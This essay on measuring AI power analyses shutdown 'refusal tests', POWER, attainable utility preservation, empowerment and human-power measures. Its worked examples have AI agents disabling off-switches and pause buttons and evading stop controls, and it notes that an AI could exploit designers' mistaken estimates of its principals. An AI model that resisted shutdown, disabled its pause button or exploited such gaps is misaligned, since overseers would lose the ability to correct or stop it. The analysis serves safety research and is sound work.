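# How assumed human competence, coordination and information change an AI's measured power

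## What is measured, and why a model of people is needed

The power of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is, roughly, its ability to bring about outcomes that serve a wide range of possible goals. AI safety researchers try to measure this ability, partly to notice when a system gains influence that nobody meant it to have, and partly to train systems that do not seek it. The result depends on what the people around the system would do, so any measurement includes an assumption about their behavior. For example, a program that handles a company's payments can move a great deal of money while the finance staff approve its transfers. If they refuse, it may be unable to move any, or it may find one clerk who still approves everything.

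Max Weber defined power as the probability that an actor in a social relationship can carry out his will even against resistance, a definition that *The four dimensions of power* (2020) counts among the most influential. A *refusal test* applies this idea to AI by measuring what a system could still achieve if its *principals* stopped cooperating and tried to stop it. Principals are the people or bodies that an AI acts for and that have the right to correct or stop it, such as the managers of the company with the payment program.

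The principals cooperate on ordinary days, so records of those days contain little evidence of how they would behave in a conflict. Whoever runs the test has to imagine them in one. These imagined versions are the *counterfactual principals*, and the *human model* is the rule that specifies what they would do in each situation and for each goal. The AI's *measured power* is what a measure of power returns for a given human model. Its *real power* is what it could achieve against the principals as they are. The *model gap* is the difference between the modelled principals and the real ones, and it is why measured and real power can differ.

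### The AI's own power

The measure called POWER, in capitals to mark the technical sense, comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They describe the world as a Markov decision process: a set of states, the actions open to an agent in each state, and the probability that an action leads to each next state. A reward function R gives every state a number and stands for a goal. V(R, s) is the most reward that an agent starting in state s can expect to collect, where each step into the future shrinks the value of a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1. POWER averages this over many goals:

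POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of ( V(R, s) − R(s) )

The subtraction removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't control, and the factor in front keeps POWER from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose the reward of each state is a random draw between 0 and 1. In a dead end, POWER is 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can settle in whichever of two states it prefers, POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

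This formula represents people only through the world model, in the probabilities that connect actions to states. If an operator controls a gate between the two states and decides once whether to open it, the agent's POWER is 1/2 + q/6, where q is the probability that she opens it. POWER stays at 2/3 if she always opens the gate and falls to 1/2 if she always refuses. If she means to refuse but the agent can trick her three times in ten, POWER is 0.55. An engineer who estimated q from normal operation, when the operator opens the gate on request, would report 2/3 and learn nothing about how much the operator could prevent.

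POWER also depends on the choice of goals. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only reward lies in the dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER, so a figure for POWER means little unless we know which goals went into the average.

A safety penalty built on the same idea is the main subject of Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. An agent's *attainable utility* for a goal is the value V above: how well it could do at that goal if it tried. *Attainable utility preservation* pays the agent for its task and charges it for changing how well it could pursue a list of other goals, R₁, R₂ and so on. Write Q(Rᵢ, s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s and pursuing Rᵢ as well as possible from then on. Each action is set against doing nothing:

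penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Q(Rᵢ, s, a) − Q(Rᵢ, s, nothing) |

adjusted reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

Here scale(s) is the sum of the values Q(Rᵢ, s, nothing), and the designer picks λ to set the size of the penalty. The hope is that an agent that keeps its ability to pursue random goals will still be able to pursue the right one once its designers have corrected their mistakes. In Turner's small test worlds, five randomly generated goals were enough for this to work.

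The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, which matters for shutdown. One of Turner's test worlds has an off-switch that ends the episode unless the agent disables it within the first two steps. An agent that planned several steps ahead and was penalized for both gains and losses did not disable the switch. A version penalized only for losses disabled it, because staying on does not reduce an agent's abilities.

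That off-switch is a generous model of people, since the shutdown never fails. Suppose the agent has a single auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step it stays on, with γ at 0.996 as in Turner's tests. Staying on for good is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 250, and being off is worth nothing, so if the penalty compares the agent left running with the agent shut down, the penalty for disabling the switch is 250. Now suppose that operators replace the automatic switch, and that they get one attempt and succeed half the time. Doing nothing is then worth 125, and the penalty for disabling the switch falls to 125, because the agent has more power before it acts and so gains less by acting. If designers assumed these unreliable operators when the real ones were reliable, the penalty would count only half of the control that the sabotage removed, and an AI that knew of the error could exploit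 it.

Turner chose the step-by-step comparison with doing nothing partly to allow for the responses of other agents, including people. But the method has no separate way to specify those responses, so they come from whatever the world model contains.

### Empowerment, and the power that people keep

*Empowerment* does without goals. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the capacity of the channel that runs from an agent's actions to what the agent later senses:

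empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′), starting from s

I(A; S′) is the mutual information between the action A and the later observation S′, or how many bits the observation reveals about the action. The maximum is over all probability distributions p(a) the agent could use to choose its actions. In a deterministic world, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach, so an agent that can reach eight such states has 3 bits of empowerment.

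Salge and colleagues distinguish an agent's actual empowerment from the agent's own estimate of it, which a poor world model can skew. *Active Inference* (2026) calls these *objective* and *subjective* empowerment. For example, a working stop control that the principals don't know about adds to their objective empowerment but not to their subjective empowerment.

Researchers have computed empowerment for both machines and people. Turner discusses an early proposal to avoid side effects by keeping the AI's own empowerment low. He objects that the measured value can change sharply with the number of steps one looks ahead, which is an arbitrary choice. More recent work measures people's empowerment. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) uses it to track what a bystander loses when an AI assists somebody else, by comparing how much the bystander's actions shape future states with and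 without the trained assistant. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses a variant that depends on how the person actually behaves. Because a person's true decision rule is unknown, the paper uses a pre-trained language model in its place.

The standard definition has no such stand-in, because the maximum assumes that the measured agent makes the best possible use of its actions. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, stress that this maximum is a way to score a situation, not a prediction of what a human will do. They also show how far it can diverge from what people care about. In their example, a person has three steps and four possible goals. One robot policy lets her flip any of seven switches that are irrelevant to her goals, but blocks every move towards the goals.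 Another freezes the switches and lets her reach any goal. Her empowerment is 9 bits under the first policy but only about 3.7 bits under the second.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure attainment directly and make the human model an explicit input. It takes the form of a *human policy function*, which takes a goal and returns what the person would do in pursuit of it. The person's capability C for a goal g follows step by step:

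C(g, s) = 1 if s already satisfies g; otherwise γ × the expected value of C(g, s′)

The expectation covers the next state s′, given the AI's behaviour, other people's behaviour and what the human policy function returns for g. If the world reaches an end state without the goal, C is 0. Individual power is then

individual power(s) = log₂ Σ C(g, s)^ζ, summed over the goals g

with ζ above 1, so that sure results count for more than doubtful ones; Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Leave the discount γ aside and take four goals, none of them yet attained. A person who would certainly attain whichever she pursued has 2 bits of power. If the human model gives her only an even chance at each, the sum is 4 × 0.25 = 1 and her power is 0 bits. The environment is the same in both cases. Only the estimate of how well she would use it has changed.

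| Measure | Whose power | Where people's behaviour enters |
|---|---|---|
| POWER | The AI's | Inside the world model |
| Attainable utility preservation | The AI's, as a change from doing nothing | Inside the world model, including what follows if the AI does nothing |
| Empowerment | The AI's or a person's, as the researcher chooses | The measured agent uses its actions as well as possible; everyone else is in the world model |
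| Individual power | A person's | An explicit human policy function |

An explicit model makes the assumption visible, but the assumption may still be false. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say their guarantees concern the modelled human and apply to the actual one only as far as the model is accurate.

### Power to and power over

The rows of that table are distinct, because an AI can gain power without people losing any. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes *power to*, the capacity to do a broad range of things, from *power over* someone, the ability to get that person to do what they otherwise would not. Illegitimate power over someone always disempowers that person, but power to need not disempower anyone. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gains wealth, which lets her do many other things, while her patients gain years in which to do things of their own.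 The standard argument that AI systems will seek power, because power helps with almost any goal, is about power to. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) likewise treats whether an agent seeks power for itself and whether it disempowers others as separate questions.

Bales does think the first can lead to the second. An AI may take scarce resources that people need, or seek control over people so that they work for it or cannot switch it off. But each of these is an extra step that needs its own evidence.

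Pansardi, as reported in *Conversation analysis and power*, rejects so sharp a division and holds that power to and power over are two aspects of one kind of social fact. *The Grammar of Social Power* (Abizadeh, 2023) instead distinguishes four notions, adding power *with* others and power *despite* them. In Abizadeh's formula, as Kolodny (2023) restates it in the reply *Partners and Patients*, an agent's social power is its capacity to bring about an outcome with the assistance of some agents and despite others.

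This fits the refusal test well. The test measures "power to", since the question is whether the AI gets its outcome, and it counts the principals among those who resist instead of those who assist. An AI can overcome the resistance without controlling anybody, because it may only have to be faster than the people resisting, or harder to notice.

### What to assume about the principals

If the principals resist, the human model must specify how well they do it. Heitzig and Potham say their measure can account for people's knowledge of what the AI does, their expectations of how others will behave, and their bounded rationality (the limits on how well they reason). These correspond closely to the assumptions a refusal test can vary.

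*Competence* is how well the principals search for a plan, remember what they need and choose between options. *Information* is what they know about the AI's actions and about their own means of stopping it. *Coordination* is whether they follow a joint plan or act separately. *Idealised principals* choose the best available plan, with full information and perfect coordination. *Bounded principals* search, remember and choose about as well as real people do. The idealised version is easier to calculate with, which partly explains why it is popular in theory, but optimal play is a poor model of people. The effect of each assumption also depends on the others. A highly skilled engineer won't stop a problem she hasn't noticed, and two well-informed managers may both fail to act because each expects the other to.

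The direction in which competence moves the answer depends on whose side people are on. Greater human competence lowers an AI's power when people oppose it, and can raise it when they help. The formal basis is an extension of POWER to several players by midco and TurnTrout (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a post in which Jacob Stavrianos wrote up a project that he had done under Alex Turner's mentorship. They fix what everyone else does and define a player's power as

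power of player i = average over i's possible goals of ( the best expected reward i could get, given the others' strategies )

Their example is a team project. Your power is highest if your teammates do exactly what you want, and lowest if they set out to sabotage you. The more skilled they are, the wider this gap, because skilled teammates can do more to help or harm you.

When players are opponents in a constant-sum game, where their rewards always add up to the same total, a theorem guarantees that the sum of their powers is never below that total. The sum equals the total exactly when they play a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own. In chess, if a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, the total is 0. When two beginners play, each could beat the other by playing perfectly against the other's weak moves, so each has a power close to 1 and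 the sum is close to 2. As both improve, the sum falls towards 0 because, in Stavrianos's words, others "lose the power to capitalize off of your mistakes".

The theorem concerns the total power of all players and identifies where that total is lowest. It does not prove that every improvement by an opponent lowers the AI's power. An opponent who improves in one way may become easier to exploit in another. Less is established about players who help the AI. The post only conjectures that players with identical rewards reach the highest total power, and any stronger rule has clear exceptions. For example, help with a task that the AI can already do perfectly adds nothing, however skilled the helper. Helpers can also fail or turn hostile, which is why Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, penalise concentrated power even among cooperating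 agents.

In the refusal test, the principals are the AI's opponents, so a designer who overestimates them will usually underestimate the AI's power, and the system will look easier to stop than it is.

### Three principals and a stop control

A small example lets us compare the assumptions on the same scale. An AI is working on a project, and its three principals tell it to stop. It keeps working unless at least two of them operate the stop control correctly. Each principal notices that the AI is still working with probability 0.6. A principal who notices operates the control correctly with probability 0.8, and one who does not notice does nothing. The AI's measured power is the probability that it finishes the project.

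The 0.6 represents information and the 0.8 represents competence. Coordination matters because two people must act, and also because their chance of doing so depends on whether the principals notice and act independently or one who sees the problem can alert the others, which the example doesn't specify. The project is a single goal, so the example corresponds to one term of the average over many goals that POWER would take. Either the AI finishes the project or the principals stop it, so any increase in its chance of finishing reduces their chance of stopping it by the same amount.

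## Theory: how skilled the modelled people are

In a talk, Alex Turner (TurnTrout) described a case where assuming perfect competence gives a strange result. A dozen soldiers are about to shoot a man. Measured by average optimal value, the quantity behind POWER, he is probably still very powerful. Human brains are not secure systems, so some odd series of twitches might well incapacitate the soldiers watching him, and the best plan for almost any goal would start with those twitches.

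The man doesn't know the twitches and has no way to discover them in time. A refusal test that assumes idealised principals has the same problem. If some obscure sequence of commands would halt an AI, principals who always choose the best plan will type it, and the AI's measured power will be low. But the sequence doesn't protect real operators who would never find it.

### Plans that a person would find

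Turner's remedy is to measure how well a particular algorithm would do in the man's place. A learning algorithm about as capable as a human receives the man's history of observations and a goal, then produces a plan. The man's power is the average result over many goals. By this measure he has very little power, because the algorithm doesn't find the twitches.

Turner also has a formal version, which replaces the best plan with a function called pol:

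bounded POWER(s) = average over goals R of the value that the plan pol(R) attains from s

The function pol takes a goal and returns the best plan the agent knows of. If the agent is a person, pol is a human policy function. Ordinary POWER is the special case where pol always returns the best possible plan.

This change can reverse a comparison between two situations. In a simplified version of one of Turner's examples, one door leads to two end states, both easy to reach. Another door leads to three, but two of these each require one exact action out of an astronomical number, and any other action leads to the third. The reward of each end state is a random draw between 0 and 1. An ideal agent has POWER of 2/3 behind the first door and 3/4 behind the second, so it should prefer the second. An agent that can't find the two rare actions has 2/3 behind the first door but only 1/2 behind the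 second.

In the discussion after the talk, Ben Pace objected that he had no good sense of how to define which solutions a human can find. He had the same difficulty with AI systems, which might eventually be able to find ways of taking more control. Turner suggested giving the algorithm a limited amount of data or stopping its search after a certain time, but said he had no clean answer yet. Either limit would give a number for the man's power, but the number would depend on the limit somebody chose. The man has almost no power if the search stops after a second, but may have a great deal if it runs for a thousand years.

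Daniel Filan worried instead that a system that has learned to play an Atari game has no obvious slot where one could insert a new goal. People have no such slot either. Turner replied that splitting an agent into a goal and a planner is a useful abstraction even where it isn't literally true. That seems fair for a thought experiment, but in practice it is hard to fill in a human policy function, because we need to know what people would do to pursue goals they have never had.

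Competence also affects how power changes over time. Rob Miles asked how an agent locked in a box can gain power by escaping if it already has a good plan for getting out. Turner agreed that an agent with consistent beliefs shouldn't expect its own power to rise. It gains or loses power when something surprises it, such as someone letting it out. Bounded principals can be surprised in more ways. A colleague who shows them a shutdown procedure they would never have worked out gives them power, even though the procedure was already available.

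### Non-obstruction

Turner used the same kind of function to define *non-obstruction*, a property that an AI has if turning it on leaves people no worse at pursuing their goals. For every goal P in some broad set, it requires that

value of P with the AI on, if the person follows pol(P) ≥ value of P with the AI off, if the person follows pol(P)

Turner would allow a small shortfall. In his toy game, a person without the AI can choose between donuts and dogs. If the AI always brings about pancakes once it is on, it obstructs everyone who prefers donuts or dogs. The definition is meant to explain why we want *corrigible* AI systems, which let people correct them and don't manipulate them. We don't know exactly which goals to give an AI, so we want one that leaves us able to pursue many.

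Whether an AI obstructs people depends on how capable those people are. A superintelligent AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would be a catastrophe for people as they are. Turner remarks that switching it on might not be a big deal if humans were vastly superintelligent themselves, because it couldn't do much to get in their way.

One reader built on this point in a published critique, arguing that if the test assumes people pursue their goals well, the AI can satisfy it with a policy that empowers people who act well and lets arbitrarily bad things happen to people who don't. For example, suppose a clerk can cancel a payment in one step, and an AI introduces a procedure with thirty steps. A perfect clerk cancels the payment every time under either procedure, so the AI doesn't obstruct that clerk. A clerk who gets each step right with probability 0.95 succeeds 95% of the time under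 the old procedure and 21% of the time under the new one.

A realistic pol creates a different problem because it includes people's mistakes in the baseline. Suppose that without the AI, people would mistakenly lock in a world that suits very few of them. The critic's example is a utopia for enthusiasts of 1980s hairstyles. A non-obstructive AI would then have to serve those enthusiasts at least as well as the mistake would have, even if serving them slightly less well allowed large gains on everyone else's goals. Turner suggested allowing a margin. For instance, the AI might have to preserve only 98% of the value that people could attain for each goal without it. The critic agreed that this would handle the likely cases.

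In reply to the main objection, Turner said that he offered non-obstruction as a way to think about what corrigibility is good for, not as a rule for an AI to follow. He also said that we can't work out a human policy function (pol). His reply defends the concept well, since we can reason about the true pol without knowing it. But it doesn't help anyone run a refusal test, because a test needs a particular pol to produce a figure, and the critic's objection applies to whichever one the tester picks.

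### Opponents who make mistakes

Turner's first idea for a theory of power among several agents was to measure what a player could enforce against everyone else's best efforts. A refusal test with idealised principals measures the same thing. He decided that this wasn't quite right, and the definition that midco and TurnTrout adopted holds the other players' strategies fixed, whether they are good or bad. The definition therefore works with any model of human behaviour, but, as the commenter adamShimi pointed out, someone has to infer what the other players will do.

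The theorem about total power in constant-sum games follows from this definition in a few lines. Each player i draws a type tᵢ, which determines what the player wants. The player's strategy σᵢ assigns an action to each type, possibly at random. Let fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ) be the reward that player i expects from the action aᵢ when the others follow their own strategies. Then

POWER(i) = average over tᵢ of ( max over aᵢ of fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ) )

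The theorem shows that the sum of these figures is at least c, the constant total of the rewards, and equals c exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

To prove it, start with one player of one type. The best action does at least as well as whatever the player actually does:

max over aᵢ of fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ) ≥ average of fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ) over actions aᵢ drawn from σᵢ(tᵢ)

Averaging both sides over the player's types gives POWER(i) on the left and the reward that player i actually expects on the right. Adding up these inequalities for all the players makes the right side the expected total reward, which is c, so the sum of POWER is at least c. The sum equals c only if no player of any type could do better by switching to another action, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

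The proof also shows that the excess over c is the total reward the players miss by not playing their best replies. When one player makes a mistake, the sum counts the lost reward twice, because the player had the power to earn it and the opponents have the power to take advantage of the mistake.

Matching pennies is the simplest example. An AI and a human each show heads or tails. If the coins match, the AI gets 1 and the human gets −1. If they differ, the payoffs are reversed, so c is 0. Suppose the human shows heads 70% of the time and the AI always shows heads. This is the AI's best reply and earns it 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per round on average, so its POWER is 0.4. The human could win every round by always showing tails, so her POWER is 1, but she loses an average of 0.4 per round. The two POWER values sum to 1.4, which is the difference between the 1 she could earn and the −0.4 she gets.

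If a tester mistakenly ignores her habit and models her as an ideal player who shows heads at random half the time, the AI's POWER is 0.

Ideal play in this sense is different from doing well against the AI's current behaviour. Suppose the human notices that the AI always shows heads, and switches to showing tails every time. Her expected reward rises from −0.4 to 1, the highest possible. But the AI's POWER also rises, from 0.4 to 1, because it could win every round by switching to tails itself. In general, if she shows heads with probability p, the AI's POWER is |2p − 1|, which is 0 only at p = 1/2. In a comment under the original post, midco describes better play as leaving your own POWER unchanged and lowering your opponents'. midco is right about your own POWER, which never depends on your strategy, but here the human's better play raises her opponent's. Principals who have trained against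 an AI's past behaviour may therefore look highly competent and still be easy to exploit.

Daniel Kokotajlo objected to another consequence of the theorem, that total power increases as everyone plays worse. This sounds as though people could empower themselves by becoming incompetent. He suggested measuring "useful power" instead, which is each player's share of the total. Turner answered that forcing a changing total to be constant would be misleading, and that the result reflects something real, since better players are harder to exploit. They didn't resolve the disagreement. Turner is right about the AI's POWER, which is the figure a refusal test needs. But Kokotajlo's objection is a good reason not to treat a person's POWER as evidence that she is in control, since the human in matching pennies loses despite having more than twice the AI's POWER.

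The theorem has limits as a model of refusal. In a real conflict over shutdown, both sides can lose, for example if the struggle ruins the company they both depend on. *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* hypothesizes that the constant-sum case is one extreme of a broader relationship between how well players' goals agree and how scarce power is. Turner has also added a note to his website's copy of Stavrianos's post, cautioning that the post treats reward functions as goals. He now considers this a misconception about trained systems, because reward in training changes how a system works and need not become something the system wants. The mathematics still holds for players who pursue their rewards, but a given AI may not be such a player.

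### A measure in which the measured person makes mistakes

POWER assumes that the measured player plays ideally, whereas Heitzig and Potham's individual power allows for the measured person's mistakes. Its formula is log₂ Σ C^ζ, where ζ is the *reliability parameter*. Heitzig and Potham derive most of this formula from requirements they think any measure of human power should meet.

Heitzig and Potham begin with the capability C for a single goal. They require it to depend only on the probabilities of what happens, to be 0 exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal, and to be 1 once she has attained it. Before then, it should depend continuously on her capabilities in the possible next states and rise when they rise. With an independence condition like the one in expected utility theory, these requirements make capability some transformation of an average over the next states,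 but they don't determine which one. Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest, the plain average multiplied by the discount γ, so apart from the discount, C is the probability that she attains the goal.

The next step is to combine her capabilities for all the goals. The measure should treat goals alike, rise with each capability, and stay the same if someone adds a goal that she can't reach. Together with another independence condition, this gives

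power = F( Σ f(C) ), summed over the goals, with f(0) = 0

Three further requirements determine f and F. Moving some capability from a goal she is less likely to attain to one she is more likely to attain should increase her power. This means that f curves upwards, so one certain goal and one impossible goal count for more than two even chances. A delay that shrinks all capabilities by the same factor should not change which of two situations gives her more power, which leaves only f(C) = C^ζ, up to a constant, with ζ above 1. Finally, if her life consists of two parts that don't affect each other, her power should be the sum of her power in each. Her goals are then pairs, with one goal from each part, and the probabilities multiply:

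Σ (C₁ × C₂)^ζ = ( Σ C₁^ζ ) × ( Σ C₂^ζ )

A logarithm is the function that turns this product into a sum, so F is a logarithm, and base 2 gives the answer in bits.

The value of ζ is still open. Heitzig and Potham argue for 2 by comparing two people who each have k possible goals. The first can attain whichever goal she likes, so her power is log₂ k bits. The second has no influence over which of the k equally likely outcomes occurs, so each of her capabilities is 1/k and her power is (1 − ζ) log₂ k. If we regard chance as holding all the power in the second case, it is natural for the second person's power to be as far below 0 as the first person's is above it, which requires ζ = 2. This argument relies on symmetry, and someone who cared less about reliability could reasonably choose a smaller value.

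Heitzig and Potham prove that in a single choice with ζ at 1, a fully rational person's individual power is at least as great as her empowerment. As her rationality falls, her individual power drops but her empowerment doesn't, so the inequality stops holding.

#### How many options to offer

The cost of mistakes is clearest in their result about menus. An AI decides how many options, k, to give a person, and each option attains a different goal. She is *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that she chooses better options more often but not always, and the parameter β describes how reliably she does so. If the option she wants is worth 1 to her and the others are worth 0, she picks the one she wants with probability

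C = e^β / ( e^β + k − 1 )

She has k goals with this capability, so her power is

power(k) = log₂ k + ζ log₂ C

A longer menu increases the first term and reduces the second. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives the best menu size, k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). When β and ζ are both 2, this is about 6.4, so the AI should offer six options.

| Options | Chance that she picks the one she wants | Her power in bits | Power of an ideal chooser in bits |
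|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 1.09 | 2.58 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 4.32 |
| 50 | 0.13 | −0.22 | 5.64 |

More options are always better for the ideal chooser, but the real chooser has less power with 20 options than with six, and with 41 or more she has less than if she had no choice at all.

An AI that overestimates her skill will therefore make her worse off while calculating that her power has increased. If it believes that β is 3, it will offer 19 options and calculate that she has 2.40 bits. If β is really 2, she has 0.69 bits, less than the 1.09 she would have had with six options. Lowering ζ from 2 to 1.5 doubles the best menu to about 13 options without any change in the person. So we need to check that two figures for human power use the same ζ before we attribute the difference between them to competence.

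Heitzig and Potham also suggest that β could vary with the situation. An AI that maximises human power would then have a reason to put people in situations where they think more clearly, for example by giving them time to decide.

#### When to ask for confirmation

Their other main result about competence concerns orders given by mistake. A person wants the AI to do either A or B, and at each step she gives the wrong answer with probability ε. The AI commits in advance to a number k. It will act once she has given an order and confirmed it k − 1 times in a row, and if she fails to confirm, the process starts again. She gets what she wants in a given round with probability (1 − ε)^k and the wrong result with probability ε^k. Write q for the probability that the round ends with neither. Allowing for repeated rounds and discounting each step by γ, her capability is

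C = γ^k (1 − ε)^k / ( 1 − γ^k q )

When ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the human's capability is 0.891 if the AI obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation, and 0.958 if it asks for two. The AI should therefore ask once, because the delay from a second confirmation lowers her capability more than the extra safety raises it.

The best number of confirmations rises and then falls as people become less reliable. It is two when ε is 0.2 but back to one when ε is 0.48, because a person who errs that often will often fail to confirm a correct order. An AI that maximised empowerment would never ask for confirmation, because empowerment doesn't account for human error. Heitzig and Potham also show that an AI can help people by making binding commitments, but that result depends on what people know about its behaviour.

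An AI that assumes people are unskilled can also give them less control over it. Heitzig and Potham study an AI that can enable or disable its own pause button. It assumes that a person will press the button with some fixed probability whenever she can, whether or not anything is wrong. In one numerical example, she has 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it. If there is also a non-negligible chance that she would destroy the AI when able to, the AI leaves the button enabled only if it expects her to press it less than about one time in eleven.

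This AI aims to preserve human power, but it would still disable the button if it thought its principals were careless enough. If they actually pause it only for good reasons, then by underestimating them it has removed a safeguard they would have used well. Underestimating people errs on the safe side in a refusal test, because it makes the AI look harder to stop, but when an AI is making its own decisions, it can become a reason to override the people the AI is supposed to serve.

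### The three principals again

In the example of the three principals, at least two must operate the stop control correctly to stop the AI. Suppose that all three have noticed that the AI is still working, and that they act independently. If each operates the control correctly with probability c, the AI finishes its project when none or only one of them succeeds:

measured power = (1 − c)³ + 3c(1 − c)²

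With idealised principals, c = 1 and the AI's measured power is 0. With c = 0.8, its measured power is 0.008 + 0.096 = 0.104. A tester who assumed perfect operators would report that the AI had no chance of finishing, when it would finish about one time in ten.

A small chance of error adds little to the AI's power, because the principals can still succeed if one of them fails. The AI's power is 0.028 at c = 0.9 and rises to 0.352 at c = 0.6. It also depends on how many people must succeed. At c = 0.8, it would be 0.008 if one correct operation were enough and 0.488 if all three were necessary.

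The principals' success rate of 0.8 also depends on the design of the control panel. Suppose they are Boltzmann-rational and each picks the right control 80% of the time when there is one wrong control beside it, which corresponds to e^β = 4. If a redesign of the panel adds eight more wrong controls, the formula used for the menus gives each principal a success rate of 4/13, or about 0.31. The AI's power against these three principals then rises to 0.77, although idealised principals would still stop it every time.

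## Theory: what the modelled people know

The last calculation for the three principals assumed that all of them had noticed the AI was still working. Real principals may not notice, so the result of a refusal test also depends on how much the human model assumes they know.

### What a group can force

Game theorists describe the power of groups with *effectivity functions*. An effectivity function lists, for each group, the sets of outcomes that the group can force the result to fall within. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) illustrates this with the Treaty of Rome, which gave the six founders of the European Economic Community a total of 17 votes in its Council. A proposal from the Commission needed 12 votes to pass. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, so together they could force any result. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg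 had five votes between them, which were not enough to force any result.

In a refusal test, the group is the principals and the outcome they want is that the AI stops. But "can force" has two meanings, which differ only in the order of their clauses:

- *Alpha-effectivity*: the group has a joint plan that works whatever the others do.
- *Beta-effectivity*: whatever the others do, the group has a joint plan that works.

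Suppose an AI can run its project on either of two servers, and the principals can cut the power to only one. The principals lack alpha-effectivity because no single plan stops the project whatever the AI does. They do have beta-effectivity, because whichever server the AI chooses, cutting the power to that server would stop the project. Matching pennies has the same structure.

To use beta-effectivity, the principals must learn the AI's choice in time. Newman, Gerding and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Dependent Strategies*, make this explicit by ordering the players so that each knows the choices of everyone earlier. Moving later never reduces what a group can force. Newman and colleagues also prove that seeing the moves others make is as useful as knowing their entire strategies. In this model, principals who can watch each of the AI's actions and respond before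 the next one would gain nothing from a full account of its plans. Not every principal needs to watch. In the server example, it is enough for the engineer who cuts the power to know where the AI is running.

For any fixed order of moves, exactly one side can force its goal. If the principals always know the AI's choice, either they can stop it or the AI has a plan they cannot defeat. When each side chooses without seeing the other's choice, there may be no such guarantee for either. An AI that picks its server at random succeeds half the time against principals who can't see where it is, and never against principals who can. A tester who assumes the principals have beta-effectivity will therefore report that the AI has no power, even if the principals can't actually see its choice and it would succeed half the time.

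Sometimes the order makes no difference. For example, if the principals have a switch that works whatever the AI does, they can stop it without watching it.

### Plans that exist and plans that people can identify

Even principals who move last may not know which of their own actions would work. Computer scientists study this problem with *alternating-time temporal logic*, a formal language for statements such as "this group can make sure that the AI eventually stops". Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski (2017), in *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information*, distinguish two readings of such a statement. The weaker reading is that the group might succeed if it guessed luckily, and the stronger is that it can identify a successful strategy and carry it out. Under the stronger reading, each person's strategy must prescribe the same action in any two situations that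 the person can't tell apart.

An operator has a control panel with two unlabelled buttons. One stops the AI, and the other disables the panel. On the weaker reading, she can stop the AI, because the strategy "press the live button" always works. On the stronger reading she can't, because the live button may be the left or the right one, and she can't tell which. If she guesses, the AI finishes with probability 1/2, but a model that assumes she always guesses correctly puts the AI's power at 0.

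If the left button happens to be the live one, "press left" would in fact succeed, which logicians call *objective* ability. *Subjective* ability requires a strategy that works in every situation the person considers possible, which "press left" doesn't. Jamroga and colleagues use the subjective version and compare it to finding a strategy in a card game that wins against every hand the opponents might hold. The subjective version also suits a refusal test better, because operators who choose the right button by luck might not do so next time.

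Ignorance doesn't always remove control. If the wrong button were harmless, the operator could press both. People can also choose a rule that works despite what they can't see. In an example that Jamroga and colleagues analyse, a coercer wants a voter to choose a particular candidate but can't see the ballot. He can still guarantee that she either votes as told or suffers for it, by punishing her unless she hands over proof that she obeyed. Principals could similarly stop an AI unless it proves that its work is safe. They would need to know very little, but they would often stop an AI that was doing nothing wrong.

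The weaker reading is popular partly because it is much easier to check by computer. The time this check takes grows in proportion to the size of the model, while the stronger reading leads to a much harder class of problems. If the easier check finds no strategy that would stop the AI even with lucky guesses, then none will stop it without them. If it does find a strategy, the tester still has to ask whether the principals could identify it.

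### Plans short enough to follow

An operator may have all the facts and still be unable to use them. Suppose the panel has twenty lamps she can see clearly, and their pattern determines which button is live. If no simple rule connects the patterns to the buttons, her plan might have to list a large share of the million or so possible patterns. Under both readings of ability, that plan would still count as available to her.

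*Natural strategic ability* excludes it by limiting how complicated a strategy may be. In *Natural Strategic Ability in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems*, Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2024) define a natural strategy as an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action. The person follows the first rule whose condition holds. Conditions can refer only to things she observes now or has observed before, and the strategy's complexity is the number of symbols in them. In one example, a voter has seven rules, such as scanning the ballot if she has one and hasn't scanned it, and cancelling the vote if its signature fails a check. Berthon and colleagues also allow actions to fail at random, which suits stop controls that don't always work.

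Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2025), in *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions*, add a resource limit. Their logic can express whether a group has a strategy with complexity at most k whose actions use at most b units of resources in total. It also lets facts be true to a degree between 0 and 1, to represent the uncertainty in people's perception.

In a refusal test, a tester could vary the limit k instead of choosing one level of human ability. Raising k never removes a strategy, so the tester could report the smallest k at which the principals can stop the AI. But a count of symbols is a crude measure of difficulty, and it depends on what the panel displays. A single lamp that lights beside the live button would reduce the twenty-lamp plan to two short rules. Better displays can therefore make up for both missing knowledge and missing skill.

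### Asking for shutdown when it is needed

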